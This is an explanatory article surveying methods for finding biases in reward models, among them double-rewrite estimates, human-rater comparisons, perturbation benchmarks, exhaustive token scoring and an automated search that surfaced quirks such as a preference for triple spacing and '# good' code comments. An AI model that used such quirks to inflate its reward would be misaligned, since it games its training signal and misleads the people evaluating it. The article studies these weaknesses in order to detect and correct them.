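One sample is a forum answer about the history of first-person shooter games, with no capital letters at the start of its sentences. The original scored 0.117. GPT-4o's longer version, which also corrected the capitals, scored 0.155, and shortening that version again gave 0.147. The estimated effect of length is 0.038 if we compare the longer version with the original, but only 0.007 if we compare the two rewritten versions, so most of the apparent length effect came from something else that GPT-4o changed.

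The cancellation depends on two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so that GPT-4o is as likely to fix a typo when shortening as when lengthening. The second is that the reward is additive, meaning that the side effects add the same amount to the score whether or not A is present. Let s(1) and s(0) be the parts of the score with and without the attribute, and let e1 and e2 be the contributions of the side effects in the first and second rewrites. For an original that has A, the difference is

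[s(1) + e2] − [s(0) + e1] = s(1) − s(0) + (e2 − e1)

Under the first assumption, e1 and e2 have the same average, so the last term averages out to zero over many responses, though it can be nonzero for any single response.

The assumptions can fail, and one of the paper's samples is a likely case. The original response listed what a degree in criminal justice prepares a student to do. When asked to make its sentiment negative, GPT-4o wrote that the degree is "unable to" do these things, and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The second rewrite restored the original meaning, and the score rose to 0.109. The double-rewrite method counts the 0.070 difference between the two rewrites as an effect of sentiment, but they also differ in factual meaning. The method can't cancel out that difference because the second rewrite reverses the change in meaning along with the sentiment.

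Reber and colleagues tested the estimator where they knew the answer. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, a feature that should make no difference to a reward model. As they added more typos, the raw comparison and the single-rewrite estimate both showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. In a second test, they replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier and measured the effect of length, again expecting roughly zero. The raw comparison changed with the correlation they had put into the data, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly, and the double-rewrite estimate stayed flat.

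On real reward models, raw comparisons showed much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than the double rewrite did, and a smaller effect of sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mostly an artefact of raw comparisons. They also tested a reward model whose developers had tried to remove several of FsfairX's biases, including length, and found less improvement than raw comparisons showed.

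This is a good reason to distrust old estimates of length bias, but a small effect can still be a bias if people prefer the shorter answer. The effect also differs between reward models. Fein and colleagues tested reward models for length, uncertainty and answer-order biases, and found that several penalise long answers.

An investigator also has to decide which responses the average should cover. Removing an attribute from responses that have it can change the score by a different amount than adding it to responses that lack it, so Reber and colleagues estimate the two effects separately. The effect of adding the attribute seems more relevant for predicting whether a policy will start producing it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations of a reward model's choices and tests each explanation by both adding and removing the relevant attribute. It also reports how often both edits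 change the score as predicted.

### Five biases compared with human raters

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) applied the double rewrite to length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 prompts for each, and collected human votes on the same pairs. They chose prompts to suit each attribute, so the sycophancy prompts all state an opinion and the vagueness prompts ask about research on language processing. They tested four reward models trained on the same preference data and three commercial models used as judges.

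They report two rates. Skew is the share of pairs in which the evaluator prefers the response with more of the attribute. Miscalibration is the share in which the evaluator disagrees with the human majority. In the invented example above, skew is 7 out of 8 for the reward model and 2 out of 8 for the raters, and miscalibration is 5 out of 8. Neither rate includes the size of the score difference, so pair 6 counts as much as pair 4.

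The reward models scored the longer response higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. They scored the response with more jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. They favored the more structured response 89.5% of the time, but people did so about as often, so this is hardly a bias. The judges chose the sycophantic response in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people split about evenly and the reward models chose it slightly less often than people did. Overall, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

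That last figure is less reliable than it looks, because the raters often disagreed. On the agreement measure that Bharadwaj and colleagues use, a unanimous vote counts as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Three people tossing coins would average 75%, or a little less if some of them voted for a tie. The raters averaged 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy. The majority verdict on any single length pair is therefore very noisy, and some of the measured miscalibration is probably noise too. The overall rates are more reliable, since coin tosses over that many pairs would rarely give a figure as low as 33.7%. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but the researchers rated those pairs themselves and knew what they were testing.

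The pairs may not isolate their attributes perfectly either. In the length example, the short answer says that exercise strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one also mentions jogging, 30 minutes a day and cortisol levels, so it contains more information and jargon as well as more words.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on new pairs in which the worse response also had the unwanted attribute. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change in benchmark accuracy. The results for individual attributes are less certain:

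| Attribute | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the intervals for vagueness and jargon exclude zero. The jargon result would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for five tests, because its p-value of about 0.02 is above the threshold of 0.01. The intervals are probably too wide, because they are calculated as if the results before and after training came from separate samples, even though they come from the same pairs. The training and test pairs both came from GPT-4o following the same kind of rewriting instructions, so some of the improvement may be specific to GPT-4o's way of writing vaguely.

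### Edits that should not change the ranking

An investigator can also make an edit that shouldn't affect the evaluator's ranking and check whether the ranking stays the same. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 such edits, including paraphrases, typos and extra quotation marks, to RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. They tested seven reward models and three language models trained to choose between two responses.

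Wu and colleagues mainly measure rankings because few edits are perfectly neutral. Quotation marks around an answer arguably make it worse, so a lower score could be deserved. If both responses get them, the better one should still rank higher, but often it didn't. Paraphrasing the prompt and both responses cut the accuracy of one 8-billion-parameter Skywork model from 91% to 75%. A few of the changed rankings may be justified, because a language model wrote the paraphrases and the researchers checked only a small number by hand.

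They also trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. Although paraphrases were the only edits it was trained on, it lost 8.7 points of accuracy on difficult conversations across all the edits, compared with 16.6 for a normally trained model. It was less accurate on the unedited pairs, at 66.4% against 70.6%.

A test like this measures stability and can miss a bias. For example, a reward model that added 2 points to any response in quotation marks would lose no accuracy if both responses had them. An edit can reveal this kind of preference only if it changes the two responses differently, and Wu and colleagues include a few such edits.

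One of them uses an accidental formatting difference in the benchmark. In every mathematics pair, the correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, while the wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the same Skywork model's accuracy fell from 95% to 73%, so part of its apparent skill at mathematics was a preference for boxed answers. A 20-billion-parameter InternLM reward model showed no such drop, scoring 94% before the swap and 95% after.

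The largest drops came from comments in Python code. Wu and colleagues added "# bad" after each line of the correct program and "# good" after each line of the wrong one, which doesn't affect what either program does. The evaluators' accuracy fell from 70–99% to 10–63%. When both programs had "# bad" comments instead, accuracy changed by 7 points or less for eight of the ten evaluators. For those eight, most of the drop therefore came from labelling the wrong program as the better one.

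## Scoring every possible short response

Counterfactual pairs can only test attributes that somebody has already thought of. When responses are short enough, an investigator can score all of them without first choosing an attribute to test. Christian and colleagues did this for single-token responses. They took the idea from Bruce Dawson, a programmer who had argued for testing mathematical functions on all four billion values of a standard number format.

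The method has four steps:

1. Choose a prompt that a single word can sensibly answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"
2. Give the reward model every token in its vocabulary in turn, each as the whole response, and record the score.
3. Sort the tokens by score.
4. Read both ends of the list.

Reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 have a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000. The tokens include English words, word fragments, words in other scripts, emoji, pieces of code and runs of spaces. Christian and colleagues applied the method to ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. Nine came from the top twenty of the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters.

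### The two ends of the list

Two of the ten models came from the same developer, but their lists look quite different. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma model scored variants of "love" highest, along with "wonder", "hope" and "sonder" (the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own). The 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored "freedom" highest and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery".

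The bottom of the Gemma model's list is mostly slurs, profanities and words for violence, while the bottom of the Llama model's is mostly code fragments such as ".assertFalse". Christian and colleagues see a stronger trace of harmlessness training in the Gemma model and of helpfulness training in the Llama model. But some of the same researchers reported in a follow-up that the developer trained both models on the same preference data. If so, differences in that data can't explain the contrast.

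In all ten models, most tokens score low and a few score much higher, although the asymmetry is barely measurable in one. The Llama model's scores have a mean of about −6.8 and a standard deviation of 1.6. "Freedom" scores about six standard deviations above the mean, while the lowest token scores only about three below the mean. The asymmetry isn't necessarily a fault, since most tokens don't answer the question and only a few answer it well.

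A random sample of a few thousand tokens would have been enough to estimate the mean and the asymmetry. The complete list is more useful at the extremes, which matter most because optimisation pushes a policy towards the highest scores. A sample of 1,000 tokens from Gemma's vocabulary has only a 7.5% chance of including any of the top 20. The complete list can also show that no token exceeds a given score. For this prompt, the Llama model scores no single token above 3.36. The list can also include answers that no investigator would have thought to try, such as "sonder".

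### Asking for the best and the worst

Christian and colleagues scored the vocabularies again with "best" and then "worst" in place of "greatest". They compared the scores with word lists from psychology that record how positive or negative a word is. "Best" and "greatest" gave very similar results. Positive words scored higher than negative ones. The score also rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words, such as from "good" to "wonderful", than among negative ones, such as from "horrific" to "bad". This held in eight of the ten models for "greatest" and nine for "best".

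When the prompt asked for the "worst" thing, negative words scored higher, and the slope was on average steeper among negative words. Christian and colleagues compare this to a human framing effect, in which people focus more on merits when asked which option they prefer and more on drawbacks when asked which to cancel. The researchers worry that asking raters only for the better response leaves reward models less sensitive to degrees of harm. However, only five of the ten models showed the steeper slope among negative words. A simpler explanation is that the models score how well a word answers the question, so degrees of badness matter little when the question asks for the greatest thing.

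Two opposite prompts also let an investigator separate a token's suitability as an answer from a general preference for or against it. The investigator adds each token's "best" score to its "worst" score and sorts by the total. If a prompt shifts every token's score by the same amount, the order doesn't change. Evasive answers such as "depends" and "impossible" ranked near the top in several models. Code fragments, sexual terms and names for groups of people ranked at the bottom.

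The low scores for groups are the study's most worrying result. On the "greatest" prompt, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored "homosexuals" lower than every other token except ".assertFalse". Christian and colleagues think the likely cause is preference data in which such words appear mostly in unsafe, rejected responses, but they did not test this. Hate-speech classifiers have a similar problem, flagging harmless mentions of words like "Muslim". The researchers also note that poor documentation of training data makes it hard to trace a behaviour to a particular development choice.

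The lists suggest that the penalty is partly for naming any group. The lowest totals in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model include terms for Jewish, African, Asian and gay people, but also "Germans" and "whites". Two of the Llama models have "Republicans" near the bottom. The right score is also unclear. Everyone would want a reward model to give a low score to a response that names a group as the worst thing ever, but few people would name one as the greatest thing ever either, so calling a low score for that second response an error requires a human standard.

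### From a ranking to a candidate cause

Nobody can read 256,000 scores, so the next step is to look for properties that predict them. Linear regression does this for several properties at once. For token i,

score(i) = a + b · sentiment(i) + c · log frequency(i) + remainder

The slope c estimates how much the score rises with frequency among words of equal sentiment. Without the sentiment term, c would also include any effect of positive words being more common in English.

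Christian and colleagues ran the regression both ways, using British English word frequencies. The table shows how many of the ten models scored more common words significantly higher.

| Prompt | Frequency alone | Controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest | 8 | 5 |
| Worst | 7 | 8 |

They call this a "mere-exposure effect", after the human tendency to like familiar things, and suspect that the base model's knowledge of which words are common has leaked into the reward. The table supports this only in part. For "best", sentiment explains the effect in most models. The result is stronger for "worst", where controlling for sentiment did not weaken the effect. "Best" and "greatest" mean nearly the same but give counts of 2 and 5, so the counts are not very stable.

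Frequency could also be a proxy for another property, such as how easily raters recognise a word. The pattern has clear exceptions, such as "Felicity" outscoring lower-case "love" in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Replacing common words with rarer synonyms in otherwise identical answers would test the effect of frequency more directly.

Regression can also help to explain why reward models differ from one another. Ten models make 45 pairs. For each pair, Christian and colleagues tried to predict the correlation between the two token rankings from whether the models shared a base model or a developer, and from how close they were in size and leaderboard position. Each factor predicted the correlations on its own. In a regression with all four, leaderboard position accounted for almost all of the effect. The best-fitting regression also included a small additional contribution from a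 shared base model.

This is weak evidence about the base model, because the factors overlap. Three of the four Gemma models ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th, while all six Llama models ranked between 10th and 20th. The regression may also have unfairly favored leaderboard closeness, which was measured as 1/(1 + difference in rank). This measure equals 1 when a model is compared with itself and at most 0.5 otherwise, so if the regression included each model's perfect correlation with itself, leaderboard closeness would fit those cases almost automatically.

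Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined the effect of the base model more carefully. They ran the same ten reward models on 54 prompts, half asking for something good and half for something bad. They looked at where 263 words ranked in each list, rather than reading only the ends. Psychologists had coded these words as relating either to agency, such as "success" and "skills", or to communion, such as "love" and "friends". The regression predicted a category's median rank from the base model, the category and whether the prompt was positive or negative. It also allowed for dependence among the 54 results from each reward model.

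On positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On negative prompts, both differences reversed. This suggests the models were not simply favouring certain words, since a model that favoured words like "success" would also rank them high as answers to a prompt about the worst thing ever. A second word list, covering moral concepts, gave less clear results. For words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference between the two families went in the same direction on both kinds of prompt, so it may reflect a preference for the words regardless of the question.

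The regression identifies the base model as a candidate cause, but the reward models also differed in their developers and training data. The researchers therefore trained their own reward models on different base models with identical data.

### Comparing the ranking with human choices

Christian and colleagues used EloEverything as a human standard. Visitors to this website see two items from Wikipedia and choose which they rank higher, and the site turns these choices into ratings with the Elo system from chess. The data covered 12,515 users and 1,805,124 pairings.

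The paper gives the number of items as 7,530 in some places and 7,350 in another. Each pairing involves two items, so items appear 3,610,248 times in total. Dividing this by 7,530 gives the paper's average of 479.4 pairings per item, while dividing by 7,350 gives 491.2. The correct number is therefore 7,530, and 7,350 is probably a typo with two digits swapped.

The reward models scored every item as an answer to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" The items average about two words, so this test also goes slightly beyond single tokens. Christian and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of item pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking, and 0.55 between two reward models. Ignoring ties, this means a reward model orders about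 64% of item pairs the same way as the humans and about 78% the same way as another reward model, compared with 50% by chance.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from how the human ratings were collected. Items had from 6 to 3,195 pairings, so some of the ratings are very noisy, which lowers their correlation with any model. The visitors also chose to take part, saw pictures, and answered a different question from the one given to the models. "Universe" ranked first for humans but averaged 320th for the models, perhaps because people took "rank higher" to mean more important. But the reward models also differ from each other, which noise in the human ratings can't explain. Five ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and another ranked "Gödel, Escher, Bach" first.

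The human ranking also provides better evidence about group names than the single-token lists. Humans ranked "Black people" about 202nd, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. A gap this large is hard to attribute to noise, but showing whether the models penalise this group in particular would require the positions of other groups on the same list. The gap was similar for "human sexual activity", which humans ranked 45th and the models ranked 5,913th.

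Christian and colleagues also report that the models agree with humans better on the items people rate highest. The correlation is 0.19 within the human top 100 and 0.08 within the bottom 100. This difference is less convincing because, with only 100 items, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.07, and averaging over ten similar reward models removes only some of that noise.

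### The cost of a second token

Scoring every possible response quickly becomes impractical as responses get longer. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, a reward model that returns 1,000 scores a second would take about four minutes to score every one-token response and about two years to score every two-token response.

| Response length | Number of responses | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 256,000 | about 4 minutes |
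| 2 tokens | 66 billion | about 2 years |
| 3 tokens | 17 quadrillion | about 500,000 years |

Adding prompts takes much less time than lengthening the responses, and scoring every one-token response to 54 prompts would take less than four hours. With a thousand times as much hardware, scoring every two-token response to one prompt would take 18 hours, but scoring every three-token response would still take over 500 years. Without the extra hardware, halving the vocabulary would reduce the time to about six months for two tokens and about 67,000 years for three.

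An investigator can shorten the search more effectively by leaving out tokens that a policy is unlikely to use. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) found that only 5,739 of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary appeared in a set of solutions sampled from a Llama model and scored for accuracy. Scoring all 33 million two-token combinations of those would take about nine hours, but scoring all three-token combinations would still take six years. A policy under strong optimisation may also find a high-scoring string made of tokens it never used before, which this search would miss. For longer responses, an investigator has to search selectively, for example by using the reward model's gradients to choose which tokens to change.

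### Chess endgames

A complete list of scores is much more useful with a complete list of right answers. In chess, public endgame tablebases store the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces. According to *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), these tablebases are exact, whereas a chess engine usually finds strong moves but can't guarantee them.

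Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used tablebases to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program whose neural network learns from games against itself. One part of the network suggests moves and another estimates the result, and a search uses both to look ahead. The researchers tested every distinct legal position in which the choice of move could change the result, across nine three- and four-piece endgames. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

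The nine endgames contain 20.7 million positions in total. A network from early in training chose a wrong move in 10% of them. A strong network made 47,586 mistakes, or 0.23%. With a search of 400 steps per move, it made 714, or one in 29,000. That count is exact for these versions and settings. A random sample of 10,000 positions would have a 71% chance of containing none of those 714 mistakes. Haque's thesis of the same title extended the comparison to five-piece endgames.

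Since every mistake was known, the researchers could look for patterns in them. In endgames with a queen against a rook, only 3.4% of the positions are draws, and the strong network erred on about 2% of those, compared with about 0.15% of the wins. They also grouped positions by the number of moves to checkmate and found higher error rates in groups with fewer positions. Plausibly, the network had little training on rare kinds of position, but Haque and colleagues only counted how common positions were in the tablebase and left the training games to future work. *Impartial Games* (2022) finds that Leela also struggles when the result depends on whose turn it is, as when any move would make a player's position worse.

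One of their examples resembles best-of-n selection with a biased reward model. The network ranked a winning move first, but it estimated a better result for a move that only draws. Searches of up to 1,600 steps relied on that estimate and chose the draw, so searching made the decision worse. With 2,700 steps or more, the search looked far enough ahead to confirm the win, so the program played the winning move. Increasing n in best-of-n doesn't correct the error this way, because it only gives the same reward model more responses to choose from.

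Tablebases don't cover most chess positions, so for those an investigator can only check whether the evaluations are consistent. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) compares Leela's evaluations of 400,000 positions from recorded games with its evaluations of their mirror images. The two evaluations in each pair should be equal. If they differ, at least one is wrong, but the check doesn't show which.

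A ranked vocabulary allows a similar check on a reward model because it contains many words in several forms. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored "LOVE" at 3.25 and "love" at 2.28, a gap that corresponds to a predicted preference of about 73% for the capitalized form. But it scored "freedom" slightly above "Freedom", so the effect varies by word. Averaging the difference over all the words that appear in both forms would measure the overall bias toward capitals without scoring any more responses.

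### Whether one-word answers predict ordinary ones

There are good reasons to doubt that scores for single-token responses matter in practice. Reward models learn mainly from pairs of full responses, so a score for ".assertFalse" on its own is an extrapolation. A policy will also almost never give most of these tokens as an answer, so wrong scores for them hardly affect training. The reward model computes its score from the whole response, so a word that scores badly alone may make no difference in the middle of a 300-word answer.

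There is some evidence in favour, but it is limited. The agency and communion results held across 54 prompts, so they don't depend on one odd wording. A similar preference for emotional concepts such as love, hope and happiness appeared in the EloEverything items, which are often phrases. Christian, Thompson and colleagues argue that the difference between the Llama and Gemma families will affect the language models trained against them. They point to the ten highest-scoring tokens, which include on average five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models. But these are scores for single tokens, and testing the argument requires text from policies trained with each reward model.

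The results are therefore best used as leads for controlled tests on longer responses. For example, an investigator could follow up the low scores for group names by collecting ordinary answers that mention a group in passing, swapping in other groups' names, and comparing the scores. If the gap persists, a policy trained on the reward model could learn to avoid mentioning some groups. Even if it disappears, the bias may still affect tasks where the whole answer is a word or two, such as classification and short factual questions.

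## Searching automatically for biases nobody has named

Scoring every possible response is practical only when answers are a word or two long, and a controlled pair tests only an attribute that someone already suspects. *BiasReducer* (2026) points out that methods for editing a reward model without retraining it usually require the user to name the bias first, although the attributes that matter vary from one set of prompts to another. Investigators who run out of ideas can ask a language model to suggest more possible biases. Suggestions are easy to generate, but many will be wrong, so most of the effort goes into testing them.

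Wang and colleagues automated this search in work presented at ICML 2026. They ran it on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2 at the time.

### The search loop

Wang and colleagues wrote 20 topics by hand, such as Python debugging and questions about the assistant's political opinions, and had language models write prompts for each. The program then searches each topic separately:

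1. Six open language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads several answers to the same prompt, with their scores, and proposes attributes that are more common in the answers the reward model prefers.
3. A language model groups proposals with similar meanings, and the program keeps one from each group, up to 64 in total.
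4. GPT-5-mini rewrites answers to make counterfactual pairs for each attribute, and the program measures the reward model's bias strength. It drops up to 40% of the attributes, starting with the lowest, but none with a positive bias strength.
5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges the pairs for the remaining attributes. The program drops up to 30% of these, starting with the ones the judge likes most, but none with a win rate below 0.5.
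6. The program keeps the 16 attributes closest to the Pareto frontier.
7. A language model writes four variations of each of the 16, using the results so far. The originals and the variations go back to step 4.

The program tests five generations this way and keeps ten attributes from the last. The judge is the main expense, so it makes sense to run it after the reward model has shortened the list.

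In step 2, the researchers don't tell the language model that it is looking for reward-model biases, because it might just list those described in its training data. They also reverse the scores, so that the answers the reward model scored highest appear to be the worst, and ask which features the answers with low reversed scores share. This encourages the language model to propose attributes that people might dislike.

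Step 6 uses the Pareto frontier to select attributes with a high bias strength and a low judge win rate. One attribute dominates another if it is better on one measure and at least as good on the other, and the frontier is the set of attributes that no other attribute dominates. The program takes the frontier first, then the frontier of the remaining attributes, and so on until it has 16, using bias strength to break ties. Adding the two measures together would instead require deciding how many points of reward are worth one point of win rate.

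### Four generations of triple spacing

The strangest bias the program found is that Skywork-V2-8B often scores an answer higher when it has three spaces between words instead of one. It came from the political opinions topic, where one sampled answer contained a typo.

| Generation | Attribute | Bias strength | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
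| 2 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 3 | Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 4 | Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The reward model disliked both typos and doubled words, so a search that kept only attributes with positive bias strength would have dropped this line of attributes at the first generation. Doubled words survived because the judge never preferred them, which gave them a win rate of zero, the lowest possible. If all four attributes had competed at once, triple spacing would have dominated typos, and every attribute except typos would have been on the frontier.

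On new political prompts, triple spacing raised the score by an average of 1.00 to 1.27, depending on which model did the rewriting. Those increases correspond to a predicted preference of 73–78% for the triple-spaced version, but the judge preferred it in only 2% of pairs.

Wang and colleagues then tested triple spacing on all 20 topics. Its bias strength was 2.37 when users wanted a conspiracy theory confirmed and 2.31 when they asked whether the model was conscious, but −2.34 for short explanations of science and −3.68 for workplace emails. The 95% interval was entirely above zero for 11 topics and entirely below zero for seven. The average over all 20 was 0.07, so an investigator who tested an even mixture of these prompts would probably have concluded that the reward model has no bias for or against triple spacing.

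Like the preference for lists on how-to questions, this effect is visible only when the different kinds of prompt are analyzed separately. Searching one topic at a time is therefore worth the extra work, at least for a reward model like this one.

### What survived validation

For each topic, the program retests its last ten attributes on held-out prompts, using rewrites from GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The researchers then removed duplicates and any attributes they thought people wouldn't mind. This left 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics.

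To pass the final test on fresh prompts, a candidate had to show a significant effect with at least two of the three rewriters. The table lists the ten candidates that passed for both the reward model and the judge, and its ranges cover all three rewriters.

| Kind of prompt | Attribute | Bias strength | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | Unsourced quotation from a named official or agency | 1.10 to 1.29 | 0.08 to 0.18 |
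| The model's consciousness | Explanations of terms in brackets | 1.47 to 2.16 | 0.26 to 0.39 |
| The model's consciousness | Claim to learn continuously | 0.57 to 0.95 | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Political opinions | Opening claim to be objective as an AI | 1.16 to 1.33 | 0.36 to 0.41 |
| Political opinions | Triple spaces | 1.00 to 1.27 | 0.02 |
| Conspiracy theories | Praise for vigilance as responsible scepticism | 0.24 to 1.05 | 0.09 to 0.36 |
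| Conspiracy theories | Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | 2.46 to 3.20 | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| Conspiracy theories | Encouragement to gather evidence | −0.17 to 2.08 | 0.11 to 0.55 |
| Unethical behaviour | Checklist for reporting the behaviour | 0.58 to 2.07 | 0.12 to 0.33 |
| Unethical behaviour | Mistakes that get people caught | 0.12 to 1.87 | 0.21 to 0.57 |

The count of ten is probably a little generous. The test checks the reward model and the judge separately, so an attribute can pass with a different pair of rewriters for each, as the last attribute in the table did. With Claude Haiku's rewrites, both the reward model and the judge favoured it. With Grok's, the judge disfavoured it, but the reward model had almost no preference. Only GPT-5-mini's rewrites produced a disagreement between the two. The same is true of encouragement to gather evidence, so a stricter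 count would be eight.

GPT-5-mini is also the only rewriter the program uses during the search, which may favour attributes that GPT-5-mini happens to add in a way that raises the reward model's score. Of the three rewriters, it produced the largest bias strength for 12 of the 17 candidates. The most extreme case was long, multi-sentence bullet points in ideas for TikTok videos, which scored 6.37 with GPT-5-mini, 0.27 with Claude Haiku and 0.99 with Grok. The final test correctly rejected that candidate.

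Another rejected candidate, ending a Python answer with "Hope this helps!", could still be a problem in practice. It raised the score by about 0.9 with every rewriter, but the judge was indifferent to it, and the definition of bias leaves out such attributes.

Wang and colleagues collected no human votes on these pairs, although they print a random sample for readers to check. Human votes are hardly needed to judge triple spacing. It is less obvious whether suggesting professional help to a distressed believer in a conspiracy theory is wrong, and in that case the finding shows only that the reward model and Claude disagree.

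### Many rounds against one

The repeated rounds may not be necessary, since a language model could propose all the attributes at once. Wang and colleagues compared three versions of the search, each of which tested 320 attributes per topic. The first ran for five generations with four variations per attribute, the second ran for three generations with eight, and the third tested all 320 attributes in a single round. Their settings imply at most about 11,300 combinations of attribute and prompt for the five-generation search and 10,240 for each of the others, so the comparison is also roughly fair in the amount of computation used.

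To compare the results, they added up the bias strengths of the attributes that passed validation, giving less weight to near-duplicates:

total = Σ R(i) · (1 − highest similarity between i and any attribute with a larger R)

Here R(i) is the bias strength of attribute i, and the similarity measures how close two descriptions are in meaning. An attribute that repeats a stronger one adds almost nothing. The five-generation search did best, followed by the three-generation search and then the single round.

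Each version ran only once, so this is weak evidence. The order was roughly consistent across topics, but only six of the 20 topics produced any attributes that passed. The political opinions topic wasn't among them, so even the five-generation search apparently didn't find triple spacing again. That isn't surprising, since the original discovery began with one typo, and it is a good reason to run the method several times.

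### Planting biases to see whether the search finds them

A search can miss biases, however many it finds. To estimate what it misses, Wang and colleagues planted biases themselves and checked whether the proposal step named them. They used three attributes that a simple text search can detect: opening with a word like "Sure", section headers, and lists. They used the same reward model as both evaluators. Whenever an answer had the attribute, they added a fixed amount to one evaluator's score and subtracted it from the other's, then added random noise to both.

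The language model often proposed the right attribute even when the noise was much larger than the planted effect. If it still proposes lists when the scores contain almost no information about them, it is probably doing so because lists are an obvious thing to mention. Wang and colleagues also conclude that the proposals don't depend strictly on what separates high scores from low ones. Planting an odd preference, such as one for answers with an even number of sentences, would be a harder test.

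The share of sampled answers that had the attribute mattered more. Detection was best when many of the answers had it and many didn't, and it fell when nearly all or nearly none did. This makes sense, because a language model can't detect a contrast that the answers don't contain. But each point on the curve comes from only ten trials. Five successes in ten would give a 95% interval from 24% to 76%, so the shape of the curve is much more certain than its height.

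The later generations can partly make up for this. Five of the 17 final candidates, including triple spacing, appeared in 0.0% of the sampled answers, and another three in 2% or fewer. Mutation probably produced many of these, as it did triple spacing. But training may never reward an attribute that policies almost never produce, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

They conclude that the program probably hasn't missed any obvious and widespread bias. The recall test supports this for common formatting habits, but it covers only the proposal step, so it doesn't estimate how many real biases the later filters wrongly discard.

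### Training a model to explain the scores

The evolutionary search starts afresh for every topic. *RewardExplainer* instead trains a small language model, the explainer, that reads two scored responses and states in one pass why the reward model prefers one of them. The training has three stages:

1. GPT-4o writes explanations for 4,825 pairs of responses, and the explainer learns to imitate them. Each explanation names one behaviour that is more evident in the higher-scoring response.
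2. The explainer writes several explanations for each of 4,000 pairs. Another language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its score.
3. Explanations that pass both tests become the preferred examples, and an equal number of failures become the rejected ones. The explainer then trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation.

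Between 38% and 48% of the trained explainers' explanations passed both tests, depending on the explainer and the reward model, compared with 35–38% for GPT-4o without any such training. Passing isn't strong evidence for an explanation, because the score only has to move in the right direction, by any amount, on one pair of responses. An edit that moved scores at random would pass both tests a quarter of the time. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, average each effect over many prompts.

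To find biases in RM-Mistral-7B, an open reward model, the researchers took 50 response pairs and kept an explanation only if it passed both tests and the reward model had disagreed with human raters on that pair. GPT-5.5 merged and filtered these into six:

- padding that repeats the same content at greater length
- polished or formal wording that makes an answer seem more expert
- restating the user's own context
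- broadening the answer to related topics
- more definite or urgent wording
- precise-looking statements of uncertainty

The list is plausible but not very surprising. The instructions for generating explanations mention length, redundancy, prestige language and confidence as possible shortcuts, and some training pairs came from datasets built around known biases. The explainer generates its own wording, but its trainers had already hinted at several of these answers. Wang and colleagues avoided such hints.

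The researchers then used the biases to retrain the reward models. For each bias, GPT-4o added the behaviour to the rejected response in 500 ordinary preference pairs, and a second GPT-4o call checked that the chosen response was still better. For RM-Mistral-7B, 775 of the 3,000 attempts passed this check and a length limit. The researchers mixed these pairs with an equal number of ordinary ones. As a control, they trained another copy of the model on the same total number of ordinary pairs. Both benchmarks below test resistance to superficial attributes, and the scores are percentages.

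| Reward model | Benchmark | Before | Ordinary pairs only | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
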